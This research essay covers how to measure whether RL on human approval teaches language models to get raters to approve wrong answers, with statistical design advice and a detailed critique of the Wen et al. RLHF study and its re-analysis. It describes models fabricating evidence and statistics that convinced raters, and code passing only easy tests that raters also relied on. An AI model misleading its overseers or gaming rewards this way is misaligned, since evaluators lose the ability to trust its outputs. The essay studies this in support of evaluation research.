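Researchers can take questions that both policies answer correctly and put the same mistake into both answers, for example by changing a 5% rate to 15% in one line and carrying the consequences through to the end. The error is then identical in both answers, the text around it is each policy's own writing, and researchers don't have to classify errors.

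An error planted in a policy's answer lacks the support the policy would have built around its own mistake. When a policy starts from a false premise, it often explains the premise, gives an example and chooses later steps that fit. A planted wrong number appears in an argument written for the right number, so raters may notice the mismatch. Planting errors therefore tests whether fluent writing distracts raters from errors in general, and it may well understate how persuasive a policy is about its own errors.

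Results also depend on which errors the researchers choose. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted a false assumption into solutions, one judge lowered its score by 0.78 on average and another by 0.15. When they changed the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer fitted it, the same judges lowered their scores by 0.85 and 0.45, respectively. A study that planted only false assumptions would therefore have found a larger difference between the judges than one that only changed the numbers. For studies with human raters, the natural choice is to plant errors that the policies have made on similar questions, in the proportions in which they occur.

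Raters should also point to the error. Tests on *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of flawed solutions with annotated errors, suggest that recognizing a flawed solution is a different ability from explaining the flaw. A rater who rejects an answer for the wrong reason hasn't detected the planted error and might approve the same error in a more likeable answer. The collection's human baselines are small: one expert for law, one for Lojban (an invented language), and a majority vote of three clinicians for surgery.

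### Do subtle errors count as misleading?

If most of a rise in f comes from a change in the error mix, one can argue that the policy hasn't become any more misleading. The large policy in the first table makes no new errors and argues no better. It only stopped making 100 obvious mistakes, and its users end up with fewer wrong answers that look right. On this view, "misleading" should apply only to what a policy does to make an error more acceptable, which is persuasiveness in the strict sense.

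The counterargument is that RL on approval can produce new subtle errors as well as leave existing ones uncorrected. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including its false positives. A policy trained on human approval gets more reward for a subtle error than for an obvious one, so training favors replacing obvious errors with subtle ones.

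A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy answers hard questions, and raters approve 80% of right answers, 20% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones. The lab keeps only the approved answers and trains the policy until its outputs have the same proportions:

| Out of 1,000 answers | Before | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | 357 |
| Obvious errors | 480 | 214 |
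| Subtle errors | 320 | 429 |
| f | 0.36 | 0.47 |

After training, the policy is right much more often, but it also makes 109 more subtle errors per thousand answers. Training makes a kind of answer more common whenever its approval rate is above the average for all answers, which was 45% before training. Real RL is more complicated than this, but the robot that learned to open the wrong drawer along with the right one did so for the same reason.

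The number of subtle errors per thousand questions is therefore more informative than their share of the wrong answers. In the first table, the number stays the same and only the share rises, as one would expect if the policy had simply improved. Here the number rises too. To find out whether training on approval caused the increase, a lab could train the same starting model against the answer key and compare the number of subtle errors. If training on approval produces many more subtle errors at a similar level of correctness, it seems fair to call the result misleading, even though no individual answer is better argued.

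Gupta and Joshi caution that nobody has directly measured whether a policy's errors increasingly exploit its verifier during RL. The verifier experiment compared only finished models, so it can't show whether RL selects for subtle errors or stronger models just make fewer obvious ones.

The harm to someone relying on an answer doesn't depend on why they missed the error. A person who approves a program with a hidden flaw has the same broken program whether the flaw was subtle or the explanation was persuasive. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) asserts that typical people can no longer consistently evaluate model outputs without help, which is a problem regardless of what made the models hard to check.

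The cause does matter for choosing a remedy. In the 2×2 example, putting every answer into the same plain style would remove only about 0.045 of the 0.16 rise in f. The other 0.115 comes from errors that raters miss however the answers are written, so reducing it would require raters with more time or expertise, or tools that check the work itself.

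## How many ratings to collect and how to read the results together

In the earlier example with 400 questions, raters approved 80 of the small policy's 200 wrong answers and 70 of the large policy's 140, so the false-approval rate f rose from 0.40 to 0.50. The standard error of the difference is √(0.24/200 + 0.25/140), or about 0.055, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 0.21 and the rise could be due to chance. If the true rise were 0.10, a study of this size would produce a statistically significant difference only about 45% of the time. That percentage is the study's power, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

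### Only wrong answers help to estimate f

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for comparing two proportions. Applied to f, the number of wrong outputs needed from each policy is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₂ − f₁)²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. The square of their sum is 7.85. To detect a rise from 0.40 to 0.50, a study needs 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25)/0.01, or about 385 wrong outputs per policy. A slightly different version of the formula, in Hickey, Grant and colleagues' *Statistical primer* (2018), gives 388. To detect a rise half as large, from 0.40 to 0.45, a study needs about 1,530 per policy.

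Right answers don't help to estimate f, so if raters judge a random sample of a policy's answers, the study needs n/(1 − c) ratings, where c is correctness:

| Correctness | Ratings needed for 385 wrong outputs |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 770 |
| 0.65 | 1,100 |
| 0.90 | 3,850 |
| 0.98 | 19,250 |

Most human evaluations are far smaller. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) surveyed comparisons at a 2019 conference on language processing and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer. If a study has 100 answers per policy and 65% are correct, only 35 are wrong. Raters' approval of wrong answers would have to rise from 40% to about 72% for the study to detect the change reliably.

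If a study has an answer key, researchers can avoid collecting most of these ratings by grading the answers first. Raters then judge 385 wrong answers and 385 right ones from each policy, so a policy that is right 90% of the time needs 770 ratings instead of 3,850. The policy still has to answer about 3,850 questions, but grading them with hidden tests takes little effort. Researchers can recover the ordinary approval rate from c·t + (1 − c)·f, where c is the share of all graded answers that are right, and t and f are the approval rates for right and wrong answers.

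Raters may look harder for errors when half the answers are wrong than when a tenth are, so the measured f could be lower than in ordinary use. The comparison between policies is still fair if every policy has the same mix of right and wrong answers, but a lab that wants to know its own raters' f in practice should also run some sessions with the natural mix.

### The extra effect of RL on the larger model

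In the example with starting models, RL raised f from 0.36 to 0.46 for the small model and from 0.52 to 0.66 for the large one. Testing whether the extra 0.04 is real requires all four rates. The number of wrong outputs in each of the four cells is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [sum of f(1 − f) over the four cells] / 0.04²

The sum is 0.953, so n is about 4,700. At the correctness rates in that example, the four policies would need to produce about 60,000 answers to supply them.

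By contrast, detecting the average effect of RL over both sizes, 0.12, takes only 130 wrong outputs per cell, 36 times fewer. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, a 2023 post on a statistics blog, explains most of the gap. In a balanced experiment, the difference between two groups' effects has twice the standard error of the average effect, so detecting a difference half as large as the average takes 16 times the sample. Here the difference is a third as large, which raises the factor to 36.

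A study with 130 wrong outputs per cell would have only about a 7% chance of detecting the extra 0.04 in the right direction. If it did, the estimate would average about 0.2, five times the true value, because only an exaggerated estimate could reach statistical significance.

Far fewer wrong outputs are needed if RL affects only one model size. If RL left f at 0.36 for the small model and raised it from 0.52 to 0.66 for the large one, about 370 wrong outputs per cell would be enough. But a lab that expects RL to raise f at both sizes should probably plan to estimate the extra effect with a wide interval rather than test for it.

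Testing each model size separately doesn't remove the need for more ratings. With 150 wrong outputs per cell, the large model's rise of 0.14 would be significant and the small model's rise of 0.10 would not. That doesn't show that RL affected the large model more, because the difference between the rises is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.08.

### Ratings that are not independent

The formulas assume that ratings are independent, but some raters approve nearly everything, and some questions mislead nearly everyone. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this dependence. It is roughly the correlation between two ratings from the same cluster, meaning the same rater or the same item. With m ratings per cluster, the required sample is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

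Suppose 11 raters each judge 35 of a policy's 385 wrong answers, with ρ = 0.05. The design effect is 2.7, so the 385 ratings give about as much precision as 143 independent ones. If each rater judges equal numbers of answers from both policies, a rater's general leniency affects both rates alike and mostly cancels out of the comparison. Differences in how raters respond to the two policies don't cancel, for instance if one rater finds the large policy's tone persuasive and another finds it irritating.

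*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between two models using real safety ratings from 123 people. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored that the same people rated many items, and 0.045 when it accounted for this. With comments that people had rated in batches of 20, a significant result required 2,500 ratings instead of 500.

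A fixed number of judgments is better spread over many raters than a few. *How Many Participants?* found large gains in statistical power from spreading a fixed number of trials over about 30 people instead of 10. Those were reaction-time experiments, so the exact numbers may not carry over to raters.

Items can also be related. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small model on sets of 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from only 10 templates. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time.

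The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats related ratings as a group. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage. But the method works badly with few clusters. When Qiu used a closely related method, resampling whole templates, the intervals from 10 templates covered the true score only 85% of the time. Widening the ordinary intervals with a ρ estimated from other questions raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. A study with few raters should likewise estimate ρ from a pilot or from earlier ratings by other people.

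Whether to collect several ratings per answer depends on how many wrong answers are available. If ratings of the same answer have a correlation of ρ = 0.4, three ratings on each of 385 answers are equivalent to about 640 independent ratings, while one rating on each of 1,155 answers gives 1,155. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also reports more stable results from rating documents once than from rating half as many twice.

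*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion and recommends up to 100 responses per item in some cases. But it simulates a different problem, in which researchers compare two models' responses with those of a large pool of people and need many ratings to learn what the pool thinks of each item. For an average such as f, one rating per answer is usually best until there are no more wrong answers to rate.

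### What pairing on items saves

Some questions are harder than others for every policy. If two policies answer the same questions, that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between them:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

Comparing models question by question and averaging several answers per question make differences in correctness much easier to detect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for a coding benchmark with 164 questions. Two models that are right about half the time must differ by 11 points for a significant result if researchers compare only their overall scores, and by 8 points if they compare results question by question. If they also average several answers per question, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough. The extra answers require only more computation, since no rater is involved.

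Pairing saves less for f, because a question forms a pair only if both policies get it wrong. Suppose the small policy is wrong on 50% of questions, the large one on 35%, and both on 25%, as in the earlier head-to-head example. If the verdicts on a question's two wrong answers have a correlation of 0.3, detecting the rise from 0.40 to 0.50 takes 269 pairs, compared with 385 unpaired answers per policy. But finding 269 pairs takes about 1,080 questions.

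An analysis that keeps every wrong answer and accounts for the correlation where both policies are wrong needs only about 770 questions, compared with about 940 per policy if the policies shared no questions. Pairing therefore saves about 18% of the questions here, but discarding the unpaired answers would more than cancel that saving. In experiments where two policies write up the same error, every item forms a pair, so pairing gives its full benefit.

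### Two sizes do not make a trend

More ratings reduce the uncertainty about the two policies a lab has trained, but not about how other policies of those sizes would behave. Suppose the true f varies across training runs at each size with a standard deviation of 0.04. The difference between one small and one large policy then has a standard deviation of about 0.057, even with unlimited ratings. A gap of 0.10 could therefore come partly from chance variation between training runs.

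With two model sizes, you can tell whether one policy has a higher f than the other, but not whether f rises steadily with size, levels off or differs only because of some other feature of the models. A straight line fits any two points perfectly. With three sizes, only one data point is left over to measure how far the policies scatter around the line, so the slope has to exceed 12.7 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. With five sizes, 3.2 standard errors are enough. A claim that f rises with size therefore needs at least five sizes from one model family, preferably with several training runs at each.

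### Fixing the main comparison in advance

A study with four policies, several KL distances and rephrased versions allows dozens of comparisons. With ten independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 40%. Researchers should therefore choose one main comparison before anyone sees the ratings and treat the rest as secondary. A sensible choice is the change in f from the starting model to the trained policy, in percentage points, at one KL distance and over all wrong answers.

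A study can have five main comparisons if it tests each at the 1% level, but it then needs 572 wrong outputs per policy instead of 385.

Card and colleagues recommend planning by simulation, which handles clustering better than the formulas. Researchers assume values for f and for how much raters and questions vary, generate thousands of artificial data sets, and run the planned analysis on each. Power is the share of these data sets that give a significant result in the right direction. A pilot can supply the assumptions about raters and questions, but it is usually too small to estimate the effect reliably. The assumed effect should be the smallest rise that would matter to the lab.

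The simple formulas still give a useful first estimate. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used one to calculate that detecting a change from 0.50 to 0.57 requires 796 independent observations per condition. It treated that number only as a rough benchmark because its own observations were repeated measures.

### Reading the results together

No single rate identifies the cause of a rise in approval. The table lists the main patterns, and "flat" in it means the study has ruled out any change large enough to matter.

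| Result | What it supports | Remaining rival explanation | Control that would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness up, f flat | The policy improved, and raters are no more likely to approve its errors | It became more persuasive while its errors became easier to spot | Have both policies write up the same errors |
| Correctness flat, f up | Raters approve more wrong answers without any gain in correctness | The errors became harder to spot, with no change in how the policy argues | Have both policies write up the same errors |
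| Correctness and f both up | The policy improved, and raters approve a larger share of its remaining errors | The key rejects some right answers, which inflates f more for a stronger policy | Have experts review every answer the key marks wrong, without seeing the ratings |
| Only the true-approval rate up | Right answers became easier to recognize | The policy is now right on different questions, whose answers are easier to check | Compare the rate on questions both policies get right |
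| f higher for the larger starting model, unchanged by RL | The difference between sizes existed before this RL run | The demonstrations favored answers that earlier raters liked | Fine-tune both sizes again on demonstrations that no rater selected |
| A rise in f that vanishes after rephrasing | Wording or layout caused the rise | Rephrasing repaired or exposed the errors | Have experts check that each error survived, and rephrase the starting model's answers too |

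The third pattern is probably the most common in practice. A change in the mix of errors could also explain it, so a corrected answer key isn't enough to establish persuasion. The study also needs the second row's test with matched errors.

In the fifth pattern, ruling out the rival explanation would not show that model size is responsible, because the two starting models may differ in other ways, such as their pretraining data. Only a comparison of models of several sizes, all trained in the same way, can address that.

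### When f does not rise significantly

Suppose raters approve 80 of 200 wrong answers from the small policy and 86 of 200 from the large one. The three-point rise isn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from −7 to 13 points, so the data are compatible both with no rise and with one larger than the ten points the study was designed to detect. Calculating the study's power afterwards from the observed three points doesn't help, because the result only restates the p-value.

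An upper bound is more informative. It is the observed rise plus 1.645 standard errors, which here is 0.03 + 1.645 × 0.049, or about 0.11. The researchers can report with 95% confidence that f rose by no more than 11 points. If the two policies are wrong 40% of the time on average, the change in f could have added at most about 4.4 points to approval.

Researchers must define "negligible" in advance if they want to claim that any rise is negligible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such limits before the comparison. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be due to chance or a fault in the method. A rating study could run the same check by splitting one policy's answers into two groups and testing whether f is about equal in both.

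Ruling out a rise usually takes more data than detecting one, because the limit has to be smaller than the effect that would cause alarm. If the limit is five points and f is really 0.40 for both policies, you need about 1,190 wrong outputs per policy for an 80% chance that the upper bound falls below the limit.

### A small design and a fuller one

The small design below tests one model before and after RL. It allows for a design effect of 1.3, which raises the number of wrong outputs required from 385 to 500. The fuller design adds a second model size and the experiment in which each policy writes up its own errors and the other's. To detect an average presentation effect of 4.5 points, as in the earlier example, that experiment needs about 940 wrong answers in each of its four cells, if pairing roughly offsets clustering by rater. Both designs include equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

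| | Small budget | Fuller design |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | One size, before and after RL | Two sizes, before and after RL, at equal KL distance |
| Training runs | One | At least two per size, with the ratings divided among them |
| Ratings of the policies' own answers | 2,000 (500 wrong and 500 right per policy) | 8,000 (1,000 wrong and 1,000 right per policy) |
| Ratings of rewritten answers | None | About 7,500 |
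| Raters, at about 40 answers each | 50 | About 390 |
| Rater time at three minutes per answer | 100 hours | About 775 hours |
| Rise in f from RL that it detects 80% of the time | About 10 points | About 7 points at each size |
| Claims it permits | Whether RL raised f for this model on these tasks, or an upper bound on the rise | The same for each size, which of the two models has the higher f, and how much of that difference comes from presentation |
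| Claims it does not permit | Anything about size, or about persuasiveness as opposed to the error mix | A trend with size, or a small extra effect of RL on the larger model |

Both designs need an audited answer key, a measure of capability that doesn't depend on raters, and enough questions. If the large trained policy is right 80% of the time, getting 1,000 wrong answers takes 5,000 questions with one answer each. Fewer questions will do if each has several answers, but the analysis then has to allow for more clustering.

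Even the fuller design would reliably detect an extra effect of RL on the larger model only if that effect were at least about ten points. Adding three more model sizes would be a better way to establish a trend than collecting more ratings on the same two.

A lab that can collect only 400 ratings, 100 of wrong answers and 100 of right answers for each policy, could reliably detect only a rise of about 22 points or more, and would miss a rise of less than about 15 points more than half the time. It could still run the study as a pilot to estimate how much raters and questions vary, and publish the interval for f so that others can combine it with their own results.

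## Checking a published experiment against these controls

In a study presented at ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues concluded that RLHF had made their models better at convincing raters but hardly any better at the tasks. Three other researchers later found faults in the training code and doubt that we can learn much about ordinary RLHF from the results. The study had real raters, an answer key and a starting model, so most of the controls apply to it directly.

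### The training runs and the ratings

Wen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reward: correctness, the raters' verdicts, and the training reward, an automatic stand-in for the raters. They expected RL to raise the training reward. If raters had the same weaknesses as the stand-in, their approval would rise too, even if correctness didn't.

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question. The researchers reduced the four options to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems, and a program counted as right only if it passed every test for its problem.

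Both starting models had 7 billion parameters. One was Llama 2, fine-tuned on 531 answers with arguments, and the other was DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned on 2,148 reference programs. The researchers then ran RL with three different rewards:

- For reading, a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena.
- Also for reading, a task-specific reward model trained on 8,525 human judgments of arguments about such questions.
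- For programs, a score of 1 for passing the two easiest APPS tests and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward imitated raters who rely on a few simple tests. Its correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between different raters' verdicts (0.63) and higher than that of the full set of tests (0.49).

For each task, raters judged answers to 250 questions. The reading task used 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, who had three minutes per answer. The programming task used ten students, who had ten minutes per program. Raters didn't know which model had written an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the answer was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

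| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Answers that raters misjudged | False-approval rate where both models were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

### Where the rise in approval came from

Correctness barely changed in any of the runs. That makes it possible to split the rise in approval using only the published figures. Approval A is the sum of R, the share of answers that are right and approved, and W, the share that are wrong and approved. With c for correctness, the raters' error rate is E = W + (c − R). Solving for W and R gives:

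W = (A + E − c)/2 and R = (A − E + c)/2

If c stayed the same, the changes in percentage points were:

| Training reward | Wrong and approved | Right and approved | Total change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | +8.4 | +1.0 | +9.4 |
| Task-specific reward model | +10.8 | −4.8 | +6.0 |
| Two easiest tests | +14.3 | 0.0 | +14.3 |

Wrong answers account for nearly all of the rise in approval, or more than all of it. A two-point change in correctness would move only one point between the columns. The run with the smallest rise in approval also had the largest rise in rater errors, because raters approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Someone who tracked only approval would have thought that run the least worrying of the three.

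The split also gives a rough false-approval rate, f, over all wrong answers, not just those to questions that both models got wrong. About half of the reading answers and a third of the programs were right, so f rose by about 17 points with the general reward model and about 22 points in each of the other two runs. So the published rises of 23.5, 24.1 and 18.3 points don't depend on the choice of questions.

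### How reliable the ratings are

Wen and colleagues graded the answers before they collected ratings. They chose 200 questions, balanced between those both models got right and those both got wrong, and added 50 that only one model got right. They reweighted the ratings to estimate approval and error rates for a typical question. The sample included only about 100 wrong answers from each model for comparing f.

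With one rating per answer, the standard error of each rise in f is about seven points. The 95% interval runs from about 10 to 37 points for the general reward model, 11 to 38 for the task-specific one and 5 to 32 for programs. So f very likely rose in all three cases, but the estimates of how much it rose are imprecise.

These intervals don't account for each rater having judged many answers. The researchers addressed this by comparing each rater's error rate on the two models. The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% with the programming reward.

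Paired tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is the least secure because it rests on only ten people.

Careless rating doesn't seem to explain the rise in approval. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both models, but this is weaker evidence because they couldn't have taken longer even if they needed to.

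The pay scheme makes the confidence ratings hard to interpret. A correct verdict on a program earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one cost only $1 more at full confidence than at 75%. Anyone who leaned towards a verdict would earn most, on average, by claiming to be certain. The researchers warn against treating these ratings as probabilities. But the pay scheme was the same for both models, so it can't easily explain a difference in ratings between them.

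### The same wrong answer with different arguments

When a question has two options and both models get it wrong, they must have chosen the same wrong answer. Raters then see the same question and conclusion, and only the argument differs. This is close to a direct test of persuasiveness, and f rose by more than 23 points with either reward model.

The starting and trained models' arguments can still contain different mistakes. Wen and colleagues report that the starting model sometimes defended one option but ended up supporting the other, or invented evidence irrelevant to its answer. The trained models argued more consistently, and raters found their invented evidence more convincing. In one example, the trained model backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and a rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

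Some of the rise may therefore come from the model learning to write a coherent argument at all, after starting from only 531 examples. That improvement still counts as persuasiveness if the error is choosing the wrong answer. But if each false statement in the argument is also an error, the trained model made different errors too. Having both models write up the same false steps would separate persuasiveness from the change in errors.

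Both reading runs began from the same starting model, yet its f was 46.7% in one comparison and 41.0% in the other. The questions that both models got wrong differed between the runs, and with about 100 answers each, chance alone could also produce a gap this large. Each figure is therefore a suitable baseline only for the run it was measured with.

### Wrong programs can fail in different ways

On the programming task, two wrong programs for the same problem can have quite different faults. In one pair, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. But the starting model's program failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's passed every rater-written test.

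This kind of change is likely because a program earned full reward if it passed two easy tests, however many harder ones it failed. RL therefore favored errors that raters with a few simple tests would miss. The trained model also wrote fewer snippets that could crash on unusual inputs, a problem raters often looked for first.

Presentation also changed, with the trained model's wrong programs having fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so raters found them harder to read and relied more on their own tests. The 18-point rise in f could come from subtler errors, less readable code or both, and the published ratings don't show how much each contributed. One could measure the effect of readability by having a third model rewrite every program in the same layout, without changing the program's behavior, and then collecting new ratings.

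### Training on the answer key

Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward and had raters judge the models' answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and f rose much less than with the original rewards. This is good evidence that the choice of reward mattered, because RL alone didn't produce the large rise in f.

On the reading task, however, the new reward did not depend on the argument. The explanations stayed unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure", which counted as withholding approval. The run therefore can't show whether the original reward models gave higher scores to misleading arguments in particular or just to better-written ones. A closer comparison would reward argument quality only when the answer was right, then check whether the model also argued better for its wrong answers.

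The researchers took the rise in correctness as a sign that their training code worked. The rise suggests that the RL algorithm could learn from a reward, but it doesn't show that the models had enough information to do the reading task well.

### One size and no matched KL distance

The study can't show whether larger models mislead raters more, because it used only one model size for each task. The models for the two tasks came from different families, but both had 7 billion parameters.

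The researchers also didn't compare models at equal KL distance. They could show that f was higher after RL than before it without that comparison. But rating several checkpoints and reporting their KL distances would have shown whether f rose early in training or only after heavy optimization, which matters to a developer who stops training early.

### What the models could see during training

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reran part of the experiment and published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* on ICLR's blog track in 2026. With roughly the original setup, they reproduced the original pattern on the reading task, in which the general reward model's scores rose during training while accuracy fell slightly.

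They also noticed that their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that the original team had released chose B for 88.5% of questions. The team hadn't known about this.

Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the input. The code cut each passage to about 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and cut passages, and it judged that in about 86–88% of examples the cut version no longer contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o answered 92–95% of the questions correctly from the full passages, so its judgment is probably a reasonable guide. Checking items for missing information before training starts should catch this failure.

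Even a model that answered every remaining question correctly and guessed the others would have scored only about 57%. The original model's accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%, near chance throughout, so its lack of improvement is almost no evidence about whether RLHF can improve reading. An independent capability test would have exposed this, because accuracy near 50% on two-option questions should prompt a check of the inputs.

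The reward models had even less information. During RL, they received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the passage. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the passages. Neither reward model could check a quotation or a claim against the text, so a made-up quotation could receive as high a reward as a real one.

The tendency to give one letter also affects which questions both models got wrong. If both nearly always answered B, those were mostly questions whose right answer was A, not unusually difficult ones. They would then be a fairer sample for comparing arguments than questions both models miss usually are. But the models would mostly have been arguing for a fixed letter, which is an unusual kind of wrong answer.

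### Accuracy rose after the repairs

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the general reward model the full passages. Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so they switched to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

Next, they restored the cut passages and again hid the story from the reward model, but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet there was no reward hacking, which they defined as cases where training reward rose while accuracy fell.

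| Model and instructions | Information available | Accuracy | Reward hacking by their definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cut passages, none for the reward model | About 52% to 50% | Yes |
| New | Full passages for both | 49% to 72% | No |
| New | Cut passages, none for the reward model | Close to chance | No |
| Original | Full passages for both | Nobody has run this | Unknown |

Their summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, which the table doesn't establish. With the newer model and instructions, cutting the information again didn't bring the reward hacking back, so missing information wasn't enough to cause it in that setup. It may still have been necessary with the original model and instructions, but testing that would require the missing run.

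Several other changes could have made the difference. The new instructions told the reward model not to trust quotations that an automatic check couldn't find in the story, which directly penalizes a tactic the original model used. Chandna and colleagues also had to adjust the learning rate and the KL penalty for the newer model. If the new runs moved a shorter KL distance, weaker optimization might explain part of the result. The researchers didn't test the model and the instructions separately, partly because each long-context run took about three days on eight A100 GPUs.

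The paper's definition of reward hacking also makes a small change near chance look important. Accuracy fell by only about two points in the original run. If the training reward rose in the run with restored cuts while accuracy stayed flat, the model must have gained reward for something other than right answers. Raters might have found its wrong answers more convincing in that run too, even though it wouldn't count as reward hacking by this definition.

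Part of the rise to 72% probably came from the model learning to finish in the right format. Measured accuracy went from 36% to 70% during training, and 36% is below what guessing would give. Early in training, some responses reached the length limit before giving an answer. But 72% is far above chance, so the repaired model was clearly using the passages.

Most importantly, nobody rated the answers from these new runs. Correctness and f can rise together, which is the third pattern in the table above. The repaired model may give many more right answers and still argue more persuasively for its remaining wrong ones. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model probably has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, but their definition would miss a model that did so while becoming more accurate.

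### Was the missing information part of the design?

The original researchers replied that the reward models' flaws were intentional. They withheld the passage to imitate limited supervision, because real raters can't check a long text for every answer. They had not told the models to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly. They also pointed out that popular RL software often cuts long inputs short, and that many companies can't afford to train on very long ones.

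Developers do train on flawed rewards, and a flawed reward is not an instruction to mislead. But the reward model's flaws don't guarantee high human ratings. The reward model didn't have the passage, while the human raters did and could catch a false quotation, so an argument that scored well with the reward model could still have failed to convince them.

A rater who has the passage and three minutes has more information than a reward model that doesn't have the passage. The original team said they had followed earlier experiments in which human judges couldn't read the whole story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, such as opposing arguments and a tool that verified quotations.

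Limited supervision also doesn't explain why the model being trained saw so little of the text. A company's raters might not be able to read a whole document, but the company would normally give all of it to the model that has to answer questions about it. With most of the text missing, the model couldn't raise its reward much by being right more often, so it could learn little except how to argue better.

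The disagreement is partly about how the paper describes the study. In their reply, the original researchers call it a model organism, meaning a system built to exhibit a failure so that people can study it. The paper instead presents the training as a standard RLHF pipeline and contrasts it with work that uses "brittle rewards designed to be hacked". It doesn't mention the cut passages or the missing story. A reader would reasonably have taken the results as evidence about ordinary training.

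### Which claims survive

The human ratings remain valid after the re-analysis because the faults were in the training, not in how raters judged the answers. People approved a larger share of the trained models' wrong answers, and on the reading task they did so even when the question and the wrong conclusion were the same. RL against a reward that couldn't check the facts made this model's arguments more convincing, even to people who could look at the passage.

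The evidence that this happens under standard RLHF is much weaker. Two of the three training runs used the faulty reading setup, and the repaired version gave the opposite result for correctness. The claim that RLHF failed to improve the model's reading is unsupported, because the model rarely had enough text to read.

These criticisms apply less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was harder to follow. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the rise in f, though they didn't rerun the experiment. The reward came from two easy tests, not a model trained on human preferences, so the result supports the narrower claim that training on a check that misses the same errors as raters can produce more of those errors.

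### The run that would settle most of the rest

Raters should judge answers from before and after RL in the repaired run, with the original three-minute limit. They should also judge answers from the run with the newer model and the restored cuts. If f rises in both, missing information isn't needed to make the model more persuasive. If it rises only with the cuts, missing information is probably the cause. If it rises in neither, the original result probably depended on the older model, its instructions or how hard the researchers trained it.

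This would take little rater time if the original effect is still there. Detecting a rise from 46.7% to 70.2% requires about 65 wrong answers from each model, or 85 with some allowance for clustering by rater. With an equal number of right answers mixed in, each run needs 340 ratings, which is 17 hours of work at three minutes per rating, compared with 150 hours in the original study.

The ratings should again focus on questions that both models get wrong. After the repairs, the trained model is wrong on only 28% of questions, so perhaps a fifth of all questions would qualify, and finding 85 would require about 425 questions. A null result at this sample size would rule out only rises above about 14 points. Detecting a ten-point rise would take about 100 hours of rating per run.

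Saved checkpoints with their KL distances would show whether the repaired run just moved the model less far from its starting point. A researcher could fill the table's empty row for the original model by using only passages short enough for Llama 2 to read in full. These runs would not show the effect of model size unless the researchers repeated them with larger models from the same family.
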